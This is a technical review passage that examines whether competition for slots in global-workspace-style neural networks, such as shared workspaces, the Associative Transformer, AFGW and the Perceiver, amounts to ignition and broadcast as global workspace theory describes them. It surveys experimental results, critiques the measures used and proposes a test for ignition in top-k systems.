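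The two versions can admit different contents to the workspace. Suppose a module is tracking a ball that rolls behind a screen. Under Algorithm 1, the module is likely to lose the competition for the input, because nothing in the current frame matches its state, and it then can't write. The ball's position reaches the other modules only if a slot still holds it from an earlier step. In the main-text version, the module's values come from its state rather than the current input, so it can write the remembered position to the workspace if a slot's query matches that state. Global workspace theory needs something like the main-text version, because people can become conscious of memories as well as of what they see.

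Goyal and colleagues say they used Algorithm 1 and a related Algorithm 2 in their experiments, but their transformer tests compare soft with top-k competition between positions for write access, which matches the main text. The transformer results are therefore evidence about hard competition at the slots, while the results with recurrent modules are mainly evidence about hard competition for the input.

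### How modules read the slots

After the write step, every module reads. Module *i* forms a query from its state *h*ᵢ and matches it against a key for each slot, and softmax turns the scores into weights *s*ᵢⱼ. The module then adds the weighted slot values to its state:

new *h*ᵢ = *h*ᵢ + sum of *s*ᵢⱼ · *v*ⱼ over all slots *j*

This step works the same way whether or not the module has written anything. In the earlier example, module 4 has a write weight of zero but can still read a slot that got 73 per cent of its new content from module 1. In the 2019 model and in a mixture-of-experts layer, by contrast, the losing modules don't receive the winners' output.

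Modules that read the same slots at the same moment can receive different mixes of their contents. Suppose there are two slots, with values (1, 0) and (0, 1). A module that scores them 2 and 0 has weights of 0.88 and 0.12, so it adds (0.88, 0.12) to its state, which is mostly the content of slot 1. Another module scores them 0 and 1, has weights of 0.27 and 0.73, and adds (0.27, 0.73), which is mostly the content of slot 2.

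The workspace thus holds content for modules to read, rather than sending them all the same signal. That may be enough for broadcast, which only requires the content to be available. The requirement that one content prevail at a time is harder to meet, because with several slots, half of the modules could act mainly on one content and half on another.

When a workspace has only one slot, every module adds the same vector to its state, because softmax over a single candidate always gives a weight of one. Goyal and colleagues tried recurrent modules with one slot and with four. The one-slot version is closer to a workspace that holds one coalition at a time, although the slot's content may itself be a blend.

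Every module must read from the workspace, because its weights over the slots sum to one and there is no null slot. In the main-text version, each module then processes its new state with a recurrent update or a feed-forward layer, and training may cause this step to discard some of the workspace's content.

### How far the broadcast reaches

Autoregressive models produce a sequence one element at a time and must not use later elements to predict earlier ones, so their modules can't all share a single workspace. Goyal and colleagues propose a separate version of the workspace for each position, with information only from the positions before it. A text of 1,000 tokens would have 1,000 versions of the workspace at each layer.

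Algorithm 2 narrows the scope further. It applies the workspace to a type of transformer that splits each token's vector into several parts and gives each part its own mechanism, with separate weights. At each position, the mechanisms compete and a fixed number win. The winners gather information from other positions by ordinary attention, then write to the slots. For the write and read steps, the algorithm treats each position as a separate example, so each has its own slots, which persist from layer to layer.

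A winning message therefore reaches all the mechanisms at its own position, including those that lost, but it can reach other positions only through attention. In a test on generating images pixel by pixel, the model had four mechanisms, all of which read the workspace at each position.

Each local workspace broadcasts its contents to every mechanism that could use them at that position. But a different content can win at each position, much as a router chooses separately for each token, so no single content wins across a whole image or text. The main-text design without the autoregressive restriction comes closer to a global broadcast, because when it processes an image of 256 patches, all of them read the same eight slots.

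### Later designs

Later work changed what competes, how hard or soft the selection is, and what reads the result. *Associative Transformer* (Sun, Ochiai and colleagues, 2023) makes patches from many images compete at once. According to *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (Huang and Wang, 2026), Fountas and colleagues (2026) built a Global Key-Value Workspace into pretrained language models. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) presents AFGW, a small language model whose workspace uses only soft competition.

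| Design | What competes | How it chooses | Who reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associative Transformer | Patches from a whole batch of images | Top-k, for example 512 of about 32,800 | Every patch in the batch |
| Global Key-Value Workspace | Parts of a language model's stored keys and values | Selects some of the parts | All the parts |
| AFGW | Messages from four modules, and an empty option | Softmax weights | All four modules |

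#### Associative Transformer

The Associative Transformer adds a workspace layer to a transformer that classifies images. In tests on small photographs, the model processed batches of 512 images with 64 patches each. The layer had 32 slots, and each slot's queries selected 512 of the batch's 32,768 patches. That is an average of one patch per image, but the patches of eight images could fill all 512 places. Whether a patch is selected therefore depends on the unrelated images in its batch, as a token's place in a crowded expert can depend on unrelated texts.

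The slots change slowly. At each batch, a slot keeps 90 per cent of its old content and takes 10 per cent from the new winners, then the layer rescales it. Ignoring the rescaling, less than half of a batch's contribution remains seven batches later. A slot thus holds a running summary of many training images, whereas a workspace in Baars's sense holds the content that matters now.

Patches probably do not need to compete at all once training is over. Sun and colleagues write that they freeze the memory during evaluation, but in another experiment they switched off the write attention at test time, which implies that it would otherwise have been running. Accuracy hardly changed on three datasets, falling from 84.59 to 84.50 per cent on one, and fell by 1.4 and 1.7 percentage points on the other two. Whether or not the memory is normally frozen during evaluation, the model relies mostly on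 what its slots learned in training.

The hard limit seems to matter more during training. The smallest version of the model averaged 79.7 per cent over three datasets, but only 73.8 per cent when Sun and colleagues replaced top-k selection with dense attention. That was worse than having no workspace layer at all, which gave 77.4 per cent. The researchers also add a penalty that spreads selection over more patches, using the same measure of imbalance that Shazeer's group applied to experts. Each slot came to specialise in particular regions of the image, while the patches that compete for the slots all share the same weights.

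All the patches then read the slots through a Hopfield network, a type of memory that moves an input towards the stored pattern it most resembles. Such a network normally repeats this step until the input settles, but Sun and colleagues run it only once to save time. A single step amounts to softmax attention over the slots, with the scores first multiplied by a constant *β*. If a patch scores two slots 2 and 1, *β* = 1 gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27, while *β* = 5 gives 0.99 and 0.01. A high *β* would make each patch read almost entirely from one slot. They got the best results with *β* = 1, so each patch receives a mixture of the slots' contents.

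#### Workspaces in pretrained language models

When a language model generates text, it stores the attention keys and values of earlier tokens in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again. According to Huang and Wang, the Global Key-Value Workspace selects components of this cache, writes them to a workspace, and broadcasts the result back to all the components. The competing components are therefore parts of the model's record of what it has already processed, rather than modules with their own functions.

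Huang and Wang report that the method improved reasoning, and that selecting fewer components kept much of the performance of a full broadcast while using less computation. By that account the limit mainly saves computation, whereas in the Associative Transformer removing the limit made results worse. The two findings may not conflict, because the Associative Transformer was tested on small image classifiers trained from scratch, while Huang and Wang used language models that were already trained. Huang and Wang don't give the rule that selects the components, so it is unclear whether it resembles top-k. *MANAR* (Jahshan, Ben Ishay and Yavits, 2026) also starts from pretrained transformers, copying their weights into a model in which a workspace-style bottleneck replaces standard attention.

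#### Whether the readers use what they receive

AFGW has four modules, two of which can look up facts. One stores who holds each object, and the other stores where each person is. To answer "Where is the football?", the model has to combine the two. It computes each word of the answer in four rounds. In every round the modules send out messages, and softmax assigns weights to the four messages and to an empty option that contributes nothing. The weighted mixture goes to every module and can affect what the modules look up in the next round. If the empty option takes 90 per cent of the weight, the messages share the remaining 10 per cent. The model can therefore weaken the broadcast, but it never fully excludes a message.

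He and Wu tested whether the receiving module uses the broadcast in its own processing or just passes on another module's answer. They gave the model a set of facts in which Jeff holds the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. They then replaced one module's message with the one it had sent for a different set of facts, in which Bill holds the football and is in the kitchen. A receiver that ignores the new message will answer "room", and one that passes on a ready-made answer will answer "kitchen". Only a receiver that takes "Bill" from the message and looks up his location in its own records will answer "hospital".

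Across four trained models, 97 per cent of answers were of the "hospital" kind, compared with 0.4 per cent when He and Wu left the message unchanged. When they kept the new message but restored the receiver's original memory queries, the original answer returned in 2,047 of 2,048 cases. The broadcast evidently worked by changing what the receiver looked up. This is good evidence that the receiver uses the broadcast, although it comes from a model with 6.9 million parameters and facts about four people, four objects and four places.

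Other models with a workspace did not behave this way. One model, in which a single module could read all the facts, barely used its broadcast. Of two models that differed only in their training data, one passed on ready-made answers and the other combined the message with its own records. So when an equation has every module read the workspace, as in Goyal's model, the content is available to all of them, but whether they compute anything with it depends on training.

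He and Wu also included models that remove the competition by always giving each of the four messages and the empty option a weight of one fifth. They report that their findings hold across different communication designs. With so few modules, a broadcast can apparently be useful even if the modules don't compete over what goes into it.

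## What experiments show about hard competition and limited slots

Goyal and colleagues tested whether hard (top-*k*) and soft competition to write to a workspace lead to different performance in otherwise identical models. They used CATER, a set of videos in which objects slide, rotate and cover one another on a six-by-six grid. The model has to predict which cell contains a particular object in the last frame. Other objects sometimes cover it, so the model may have to infer its location from earlier frames.

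| Model | Top-1 accuracy (%) | Top-5 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Workspace, soft competition | 71.33 ± 0.34 | 88.3 ± 0.05 |
| Workspace, hard competition | 71.07 ± 0.04 | 88.6 ± 0.49 |
| Ordinary self-attention | 70.83 ± 0.44 | 87.8 ± 0.08 |
| Set Transformer | 65.3 ± 0.03 | 83.6 ± 0.01 |

Top-5 accuracy counts an answer as correct if the right cell is among the model's five best guesses. Soft competition is ahead by 0.26 points on top-1 accuracy, and hard competition is ahead by 0.3 points on top-5. Both gaps are within the reported margins of error, so the type of competition made no detectable difference on this task. Having a workspace improved on ordinary self-attention by at most half a point on top-1 accuracy and 0.8 points on top-5.

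The Set Transformer, an earlier design, did clearly worse. It also passes information through a small set of vectors, but it doesn't carry them from one layer to the next. Carrying the slots' contents between layers may therefore matter more than how modules compete for the slots, although the two designs differ in other ways too.

The bottleneck in this experiment was also very loose. The model receives each video as ten inputs, each built from five sampled frames, and these ten positions compete to write to the workspace. At each layer, five of them can write to eight slots. With limits like these, hard and soft competition can be almost the same. If the ten write scores were spaced half a point apart, for example, softmax would already give the top five 92 per cent of the weight, so cutting off the other five would change little. The workspace doesn't save computation here either, because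 writing and reading requires 160 scores, while comparing every position with every other requires 100.

A tighter limit might give a different result. In the Associative Transformer, each slot took only 1.6 per cent of the competing patches, and replacing top-k with dense attention lowered average accuracy by about six points. That model differs from Goyal's in its task and its slowly changing memory, so the tightness of the limit is only one possible explanation. Training the CATER model with *k* set to 1, 2 and 5 would test this directly.

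Other results favour the workspace but don't isolate the effect of hard competition. Goyal and colleagues trained networks of ten recurrent modules on one Atari game and then on another, for 36 pairs of games. Networks with a workspace scored higher, by a median of 13 per cent on the first game and 11 per cent on the second. But the networks without a workspace already had hard competition for the input, so the gain comes from how the modules communicate.

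In one test, four mechanisms generated images of handwritten digits pixel by pixel. Without a workspace, one mechanism was active for every pixel, whereas with a workspace, one mechanism concentrated on the digits and two others covered different parts of the background. This is some evidence that a workspace encourages specialisation, which global workspace theory assumes.

### How many slots help

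Goyal and colleagues also varied the number of slots. They added a workspace to SCOFF, a modular recurrent network designed to track separate objects, and trained it to predict the next frame of a video of bouncing balls. The separation score in the table is the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 when the model assigns each ball to its own module and about 0 when it does no better than random assignment.

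| Slots | Separation of the balls | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| No workspace | 0.28 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.135 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.059 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.039 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.080 |

With two slots, the model did worse than with no workspace. With five or eight it did far better, and with ten most of the benefit disappeared. Goyal and colleagues take the decline at ten slots as support for their claim that a communication channel should have limited bandwidth. The table supports only the narrower claim that a workspace can be too small or too large for a task. Goyal and colleagues don't report the number of balls or writers for these scores, so it isn't clear why five slots should be best. The ten-slot network may also simply have been harder to train.

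The best sizes are closer to human working memory, which holds several items at once, than to Baars's workspace, which holds a single coalition. Goyal and colleagues also compare their slots to working memory, which they say has fewer than ten.

The score changes abruptly between four and five slots and again between eight and ten, but each row of the table is a separately trained network. These changes therefore aren't evidence of a threshold at which a content abruptly enters any one network. To test for one, an experimenter would have to vary the signal and keep the network the same.

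Another experiment tested whether the slots' memory matters. The model had to answer questions about images of six coloured shapes, such as "What is the shape of the object closest to the red object?" When Goyal and colleagues reset the slots at each of the transformer's four layers, the model learned much more slowly. Replacing the workspace with two rounds of ordinary self-attention per layer also worsened results, so the benefit doesn't come just from an extra round of communication.

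This is evidence that carrying slot contents from layer to layer helps. But the positions still hold information about the image at every layer, whether or not the slots do, so this persistence differs from the kind found in ignition.

Of these experiments, a longer prediction task with bouncing balls comes closest to removing the input. The model received ten real frames and then had to predict the next 35 without any more. The workspace version made smaller errors than the same recurrent modules without a workspace, and its advantage grew with the number of steps and the number of balls. However, the model's own predictions replaced the missing frames, so its modules always had something to process. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the slots would hold their contents without any input.

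### Removing slots from trained agents

In *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, Phua (2025) removed workspace slots from trained agents. The agents move around a small simulated room and see two brief cues, a colour and a type of object. After a delay, they have to report the colour if one signal appears and the object if another does. The workspace has four slots, and the cues can reach the agent only through it.

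Phua trained 20 agents to imitate a program that solves the task perfectly. With all four slots, the agents got both reports right in 99.5 per cent of episodes. With two slots, they succeeded in 28.1 per cent, and with none they never did. Guessing would succeed about 2 per cent of the time.

The collapse at zero slots follows from the design, because an agent without slots never receives the cues. The drop at two slots is more informative, but it may have occurred partly because the component that chooses actions had learned to read four slots and then got information from only two. Phua gives the standardised size of this drop as 9.70 in one place and 1.65 in another, but it is large by either figure.

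In a separate pilot with five agents, Phua tested whether information about a cue was still present during the delay by training a linear decoder, a simple classifier, to recover the cue from an agent's internal state. The decoder scored about 0.51 above its baseline with one to four slots, and 0.12 below it with none. A perfect decoder would score about 0.5 on this scale, so one slot was enough to preserve the cue almost completely.

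At two slots, the decoder still worked but the agents usually failed. The comparison isn't exact, because the decoder had to recover one two-way distinction while the agents had to report two cues. But it is a reason for caution about treating decodable information as accessible, since an outside decoder may find information that the system itself cannot use.

Phua describes the collapse at zero slots as "ignition-analogous", but does not claim to have found a phase transition or estimated a threshold. Phua also says that the experiments with these agents test the effects of limited capacity rather than competition for access. Each new item, whether weak or strong, goes into the first empty slot. If all the slots are full, it replaces the contents of a fixed slot.

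Another problem is that Phua's measure of broadcast compares the contents of the slots with one another rather than measuring how many modules read them. It is highest when each slot is equally similar to all the others, and its value depends heavily on the number of slots. With four equally similar slots it is 0.67, but with two it is practically zero because each slot has only one other slot to resemble. Phua reported 0.66 with four slots and 0.03 with two, so the apparent loss of broadcast after removing two slots follows almost entirely from the formula.

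The measure of ignition, the steepest rise in the workspace's total activity, was 0.15 with four slots, 0.06 with two and 0 with none. Writing a vector into an empty slot immediately raises the total, so a simple memory store can produce a steep rise without a threshold or feedback.

In a version of the masking procedure, Phua followed a cue with a series of distractors. The cue's signal in the workspace was equally strong at first with two slots and with four. With two slots, it lasted only until about the second distractor, while with four it lasted beyond the fourth. The writing rule explains the difference. With two slots, the cue takes the first, one distractor takes the second, and the next distractor overwrites the cue. The content lasts until something replaces it, regardless of its strength.

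Phua also added random noise to the slots. Noise only 4 per cent as large as the signal reduced the accuracy of the agents' reports from 100 to 75 per cent. The self-exciting unit described earlier would recover from a disturbance this small, because its feedback returns it to its high state. These slots have no such feedback, so errors pass straight to the part of the agent that chooses an action. A related group of agents, with an added module that monitors the workspace, tolerated noise half as large as the signal. They tolerated it even when Phua switched the monitor off, so the reason for their robustness is unclear.

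### Sharp transitions across layers

Researchers have also looked for ignition in language models that have no explicit workspace. Rahbar (2026), in *The Ignition Index*, trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers like Phua's decoder, to read grammatical and other linguistic information from each layer of 12 models. Rahbar then fitted an S-shaped curve to the probes' accuracy:

accuracy at layer *ℓ* = low + (high − low) / (1 + exp(−*β*(*ℓ* − *ℓ*₀)))

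Here *ℓ*₀ is the layer at which accuracy has risen halfway, and *β*, the Ignition Index, is the steepness of the rise. A high value means that the information becomes readable abruptly at one point in the network rather than gradually over many layers.

The index averaged 130.0 for nine attention-based transformers and 68.7 for two Mamba models. Mamba is a state-space model, which carries a running summary along the text instead of comparing tokens by attention. Rahbar attributes the gap to attention, which can send information from any token to any later one, and considers this consistent with global broadcast. The index fell from 113.1 to 11.8 when Rahbar shuffled the labels the probes had to learn, so it responds to real information in the models.

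The comparison between architectures is weaker than it looks from the averages. One Mamba model scored 111.5, higher than two of the transformers, and the other scored 78.9. The average of 68.7 is lower than both scores, so the three numbers can't all come from the same estimates.

The units are a more serious problem. By the formula, accuracy takes 4.39/*β* layers to go from 10 to 90 per cent of its rise, which is 0.03 of a layer when *β* = 130. But Rahbar could measure accuracy only at whole layers, so the data can show only that it jumped between one layer and the next. If the midpoint is halfway between layers 10 and 11, then with *β* = 10, accuracy is at 0.7 per cent of its rise at layer 10 and 99.3 per cent at layer 11. With *β* = 130, it is at 0 and 100 per cent. Ordinary measurement error would hide this difference, even though one index is 13 times the other.

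Rahbar's graphs plot depth as a fraction of the network, not in layers. If the fits used that scale, an index of 130 would mean a transition about 0.8 layers wide in a 24-layer model, which is still too narrow to measure. Rahbar's listed widths fit neither scale. One 48-layer model has an index of 135 and a listed width of 31.4, but that index would give a width of 0.03 layers if depth were measured in layers and 1.6 layers if it were measured as a fraction. Also, 23 per cent of the fits reached the maximum value Rahbar allowed, 300. Without those fits, transformers still have a higher average index than Mamba (77.2 against 36.4), but the same problem with units applies.

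An abrupt change between layers also has a simpler explanation than ignition. Rahbar's probes read only the last token. If one attention layer copies the relevant information to that token, the probes will suddenly succeed, even if the network has no threshold or self-amplification.

Rahbar varied the strength of the input by masking a proportion of the words. The prediction that stronger inputs would give a higher index failed, and several models had their highest values with weak or intermediate inputs. Rahbar suggests that a weak input either gets through at a single layer or doesn't get through at all. Poor fits could also explain the result, because the fits that reached the maximum came mostly from heavily masked inputs, where the probes' accuracy was close to chance.

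The failed prediction is only weak evidence against ignition, because the theory predicts an abrupt change as the input gets stronger, whereas the index measures an abrupt change as the input passes through the layers. In the experiments with masked digits, steepness was a property of a single curve across all the delays. A closer test would keep the layer fixed and plot accuracy against input strength. Rahbar's measurements already include accuracy at six strengths for every layer, which would allow a rough version of this test.

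One of the 12 models, Huginn, does have a loop. It applies the same block of layers up to dozens of times. Rahbar expected it to have the highest index, but it scored 111.0, below the transformer average. Its index rose to 234.8 when measured across repetitions of the block instead of across depth. This result is interesting because ignition needs a loop, according to the theory, but the transition is again too narrow to measure, at about a fiftieth of one repetition.

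None of the 12 models is a mixture of experts, so the index provides no evidence on whether top-k routing makes a transition more or less abrupt.

### Hubs that both receive and send

Other work tries to identify a workspace by its connections instead of by abrupt changes. Kanai (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Formulation of Global Workspace Theory*, starts from the idea that a workspace must receive activity from the rest of a network and return effects to it. For any group of units, the method describes how its internal state *z* changes:

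next *z* = *A* · *z* + *B* · *u*, and output = *C* · *z*

Here *u* is the activity arriving from the rest of the network, *B* determines how it enters the group, *A* determines how the group's state changes by itself, and *C* determines how that state affects the rest of the network. The group is reachable if outside activity can drive its state. It is observable if differences in its state produce different effects outside.

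A group can have both properties and still fail to pass anything on. Suppose its state has two parts, where input enters only the first and only the second affects anything outside the group. If *A* keeps the parts separate, no input ever produces an output. But if *A* passes 0.4 of the first part to the second at each step, an input of 1 produces an output of 0.4 two steps later, since it takes one step to enter the first part and another to reach the second. Kanai therefore measures whether the parts of the state that the network can drive are also the parts that affect the network, a property called alignment.

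Kanai tested the method on an artificial network of 64 units, with one planted workspace and several imitations, each made of four units. The score multiplies the strength of the connection through a group of units by measures of how many independent routes the group contains and how many pairs of modules it links.

| Group of four units | Alignment (maximum 1) | Independent routes (maximum 4) | Score |
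|---|---|---|---|
| Planted workspace | 0.98 | 3.84 | 3.242 |
| Units that mainly send | 0.90 | 3.40 | 0.078 |
| Units that mainly receive | 0.97 | 3.48 | 0.080 |
| Two senders and two receivers | 0.15 | 2.96 | 0.245 |
| Densely connected hub | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.668 |

The one-sided groups scored close to zero because hardly anything passed through them. The mixed group could receive and send, but had almost no route between its receivers and its senders. A simpler measure that ignored this route ranked the mixed group above the real workspace. The dense hub worked in both directions, but all its units carried essentially the same signal.

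Top-k routers look like poor candidates for a workspace by these criteria, though this is an inference from Kanai's method, not one of its results. A router is reachable, because the token's vector determines its scores, and it affects the rest of the network through its choice of experts. But the token's content does not pass through it. Two tokens with very different meanings could get the same scores, and the router would treat them identically. When *k* is 2 and the gate values sum to one, the router passes on only its choice of two experts and one free number. It is therefore closer to the dense hub than to the planted workspace.

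Another of Kanai's simulations might be a better comparison. In it, a signal about the context opens or closes a route between receiving and sending units. The group had the capacity to link other parts of the network even with the route closed, but information hardly passed through unless the route was open. A router could serve the same function by deciding which experts lie on the route, while the residual stream or a set of slots carries the content.

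Workspace slots are more plausible candidates because modules both write to them and read from them, but top-k selection makes them hard to measure. A losing module's message has a weight of exactly zero, so a small change to it has no effect on the slots, though a large change might put the module into the top *k*. Kanai points out that measurements based on small changes can miss a gate that only a larger change would open. In a simulation with hard thresholds, averaging over random noise solved this problem, much as noise made the selection of experts trainable.

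The method doesn't require a threshold or an all-or-none response, so it tests for something closer to broadcast than to ignition. It also isn't meant to measure consciousness. Kanai leaves open which of its components conscious access requires, and a preliminary analysis of recordings from four macaques illustrates why. Deep anaesthesia roughly doubled the combined score because brain activity became stronger and more regular, even though alignment fell by about a tenth.

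### A test for ignition in top-k systems

A more direct test would vary the strength of a signal in a single trained network and then take the signal away. A good subject would be a shared-workspace model with recurrent modules, in which the slots choose the *k* writers. Bare top-k selection has no feedback, but in this model the modules read the slots and then write to them again, so the outcome isn't obvious in advance. The procedure could go as follows:

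1. Give one module a signal mixed with random noise and keep the other modules' inputs constant. Raise the signal's strength from zero in small steps, with several hundred noise samples at each one.
2. At every step, record the write scores and the modules selected.
3. Record the content of the slots, and measure how much of it represents the signal.
4. Train a decoder to detect the signal in the states of modules that did not write. Then repeat the measurement with those modules cut off from the slots. If the decoder still works, the information reached them by another path.
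5. Replace the signal with noise alone and continue recording for many steps.

The signal's strength has to vary relative to the rest of the module's input, because many networks rescale their vectors to a standard size, which would cancel a change in overall strength.

| Measurement | Pattern predicted by ignition | Pattern predicted by bare selection |
|---|---|---|
| Weak signal | The signal does not become established in the slots | *k* modules write, however low their scores |
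| Signal near the threshold | At one strength, the signal is either fully present or nearly absent, depending on noise | The signal's module wins or loses, and the slot gets whatever it sent |
| Modules that did not write | Many of them carry the signal, but only on trials when it gets in | They carry whatever won, if they read the slots |
| After the signal stops | The content stays at a level that no longer depends on the signal's original strength | The content disappears when the next selection replaces it |
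| Signal slowly weakened | The content survives at strengths too weak to have let it in | The content enters and leaves at the same strength |

The middle rows of the table are the least decisive evidence of ignition, because other mechanisms can produce the same results. Noise near a selection boundary is enough to produce two kinds of trial, and a workspace that every module reads can make a content widely available without ignition. The recordings made after the signal stops should count the most.

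Even these results need careful interpretation, because a slot with memory can also hold a content for some time. If the forget gate keeps 90 per cent of the content at each step and nothing new arrives, contents with strengths of 0.8 and 0.4 fall to about 0.47 and 0.24 after five steps, so the first is still twice as strong as the second. A forget gate set very close to 1 would make a content last a long time, but at close to its original strength. In the self-exciting unit, activity levels of 0.7 and 0.9 both settle at 0.993 once the input has gone, while a level of 0.4 falls back almost to zero. Ignition thus removes differences between the signals that trigger it and increases the difference between those signals and the ones that don't.

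Two interventions would help identify the cause. The first holds the set of writers fixed while the signal gets stronger. If the jump in the slots disappears, the change of writers caused it, not amplification. The second blocks the modules' messages to the slots after the signal stops. If a loop between modules and slots sustains the content, the content should fade. If the forget gate is storing the content, blocking the messages should make little difference.

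A mixture-of-experts model would need a different version of the test. Experts that the router doesn't select have no state to decode the signal from, so the decoder would have to read later layers and later tokens. Removing the input is also harder, because later tokens can still attend to the token that carried the signal. The experimenter would have to block attention to that token and then check whether later tokens still carry the content.

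It is unclear whether anyone has run the whole test. Phua's agents had no competition for slots, and Rahbar varied the input in models that had no top-k selection. Methods exist for some of the measurements. For example, Huang and Wang read concepts from the internal states of vision-language models, then alter them to see how the answers change. In one of their training experiments, concepts became readable early, but the ability to select the ones relevant to a question became reliable only later. A network could therefore broadcast its contents before it selects them reliably, so it would make sense to repeat the test at several stages of training.

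## Whether competition for slots amounts to ignition

A shared workspace is closer to global workspace theory than expert routing is, because every module can read the winning content. Whether the competition for its slots amounts to ignition depends on what "ignition" means. Some researchers use the word for the function of getting selected content into the workspace, and others for the abrupt, self-amplifying process by which the brain does this.

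### The argument from ignition's job

The case for saying yes runs as follows:

1. What matters about ignition is its job, which is to admit a selected content to the workspace and so make it available to all the modules.
2. Top-k writing followed by universal reading does this job.
3. A shared workspace with top-k writing therefore has what matters about ignition.

The neuronal version of the theory gives this argument some support. Dehaene and Naccache describe conscious processing as the function of temporarily selecting one piece of information and broadcasting it to all the processors that can receive it. They call ignition a signature of conscious access, and a signature can be missing when the thing it indicates is present, as when an infection causes no fever.

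Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini defend the focus on what a workspace does by citing four uses from Baars's work. A workspace sorts important information from unimportant, keeps the system's picture of the world coherent, lets several specialised processes cooperate on one problem, and helps the system detect its own errors. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt that coherent action or efficient information processing needs ignition, the particular nonlinear activation found in the brain, so they leave it out of their conditions for consciousness.

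Coherence is the hardest of these uses for a shared workspace to support, because top-2 writing can blend two conflicting messages in one slot. Ignition can keep incompatible contents apart, but so can a single slot with *k* = 1. Coherence is therefore a reason for designers to want exclusive access, but not ignition in particular.

The argument has two weaknesses. The first is that top-k determines only which content gets in, while ignition also determines whether any does. Plain top-k always admits *k* writers, so whether any content gets in depends on the slot's gates.

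Second, different processes can do the same job, just as a vote and a fight can each decide who leads a group. The argument therefore shows, at most, that a shared workspace has a substitute for ignition.

### The Perceiver as a workspace

*The Perceiver Architecture is a Functional Global Workspace* (Juliani, Kanai and Sasai, 2022) makes the most developed case that competition for slots amounts to ignition. The Perceiver is a general-purpose network whose designers did not have global workspace theory in mind. Juliani and colleagues treat a small set of its vectors as the workspace. These vectors read from the input modules by cross-attention, with queries from the workspace and keys and values from the modules. They then exchange information by self-attention, and finally the output modules read from them by cross-attention.

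In their introduction, Juliani and colleagues define ignition much as Dehaene does, with recurrent amplification and a critical threshold. Their list of the properties that a model of the workspace must have omits both. The relevant property in the list is selective attention over the modules, which they say corresponds to "so-called ignition and broadcasting". In *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022), written with Kai Arulkumaran, they similarly describe attention as the policy for admitting relevant information to the workspace and keeping the rest out. The Perceiver meets this criterion, as would almost any network that uses attention to fill a memory.

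The experiments compare the full Perceiver with three reduced versions. The first has no self-attention, so the workspace carries its state forward unchanged between reading and writing. The second replaces cross-attention with a feed-forward network, and the third makes both changes. Each model has four visual modules (one for each quarter of the screen), a motor module for responses, and a workspace of 512 units divided into four equal parts.

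In the simplest task, the model named a digit on the screen. In the two-back task, it named the digit from two steps earlier. In some tests, the digit appeared in a different quarter of the screen than in training, and in others a paler digit appeared elsewhere as a distractor. In the hardest task, cue-recall, a symbol indicated whether to add digits or find the smallest or largest. Plus signs then marked one to four quarters of the screen, and digits appeared in all four. The model had to apply the operation only to the digits in the marked quarters.

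| Task | Full Perceiver | No self-attention | No cross-attention | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the digit | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Name the digit, new position | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Name the digit, with distractor | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Two-back | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Two-back, new position | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Two-back, with distractor | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
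| Cue-recall | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The figures are proportions of correct answers. Cross-attention matters when a digit moves, because a model without it has learned to detect digits only in a fixed place. The distractor tests measure selection more directly, and their results are mixed. The full Perceiver did best on two-back with a distractor, but it had the lowest average of the four when the task was only to name the digit. It scored below a version that Juliani and colleagues describe as having limited capacity for selective attention.

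They also write that the full Perceiver significantly beat all three reduced versions on cue-recall, and that none of the reduced versions did better than chance. But their table gives the version without self-attention the same score as the full Perceiver, 0.56. If the table is right, cross-attention was essential to the most comprehensive task and self-attention made no difference to it.

None of the tasks tests for ignition as the paper's introduction defines it. The distractor experiment could test for it if the experimenters raised the distractor's contrast in small steps, from nearly invisible to as dark as the target. If the network had a threshold, errors would rise abruptly at some contrast instead of smoothly.

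The experiments also provide little evidence about wide availability. The models produced one response and a reconstruction of the picture at each step, so few parts of the system had to use the workspace's contents. On a related point, Goyal and colleagues note that the Perceiver's workspace queries the input repeatedly but, unlike their own design, does not maintain separate representations of the specialists. Juliani and colleagues nevertheless expect Goyal's workspace to show similar advantages.

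The Perceiver is relevant to the question of top-k selection mainly because its competition is soft. If it has the features of ignition that matter, a network can have them without top-k selection.

### The argument from how ignition works

Ignition is a feedback process that ends with the content either in the workspace or out of it, whereas top-k selection only ranks the current scores. On this argument, regardless of its function, top-k selection is not ignition.

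Dehaene and Naccache apply this standard to the J-space, the set of reportable contents that Gurnee and colleagues found in Claude. They accept that its capacity is limited, but they also ask for "nonlinear, competitive, all-or-none entry". They allow contents to vary in intensity once they are in the workspace, but they think a content should be either present or absent, depending on whether other contents already occupy the available capacity.

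Top-k writing does not reliably separate presence from intensity in this way. For example, if *k* is 2 and the two highest write scores are 10 and 0, the winners' weights are 0.99995 and 0.00005. The runner-up has won a place, but its message is almost undetectable in the slot. Winning guarantees a substantial share only when *k* is 1.

Dehaene and Naccache propose three tests. In the first, an experimenter shows a multimodal model an image at increasing contrast. Workspace contents should switch on abruptly, while activity in earlier layers rises steadily. In the second, a stricter version of the first, the experimenter presents stimuli exactly at the threshold and checks whether the outcomes across runs form two clusters. In the third, the experimenter asks the model to hold two concepts in mind at once. One concept should obstruct the other from entering the workspace.

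The dual-task test would be less informative for slots than it is for people. When people attend to one thing, their perception of another can be delayed by hundreds of milliseconds. Suppose two modules each have an urgent message, but there is only one slot and *k* = 1. The losing module keeps its state and may win at the next step, so its message can also arrive late. A narrow bottleneck is enough to cause this delay. With two slots and *k* = 2, the interference might vanish, even though the selection rule is the same.

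Gurnee and colleagues found that holding a concept in mind during arithmetic made Claude's performance moderately worse. Dehaene and Naccache take this as a sign of limited capacity, but say it is unclear whether Claude's limits resemble those of the human workspace.

A defender of the argument from ignition's function could object that this treats a detail of brains as essential. Dehaene and Naccache do call some implementation details "largely irrelevant" to whether machines can be conscious, but they mean that the brain's workspace uses neurons with long axons, while the J-space uses directions in ordinary units. They list the missing demonstration of ignition as a separate difference between the two.

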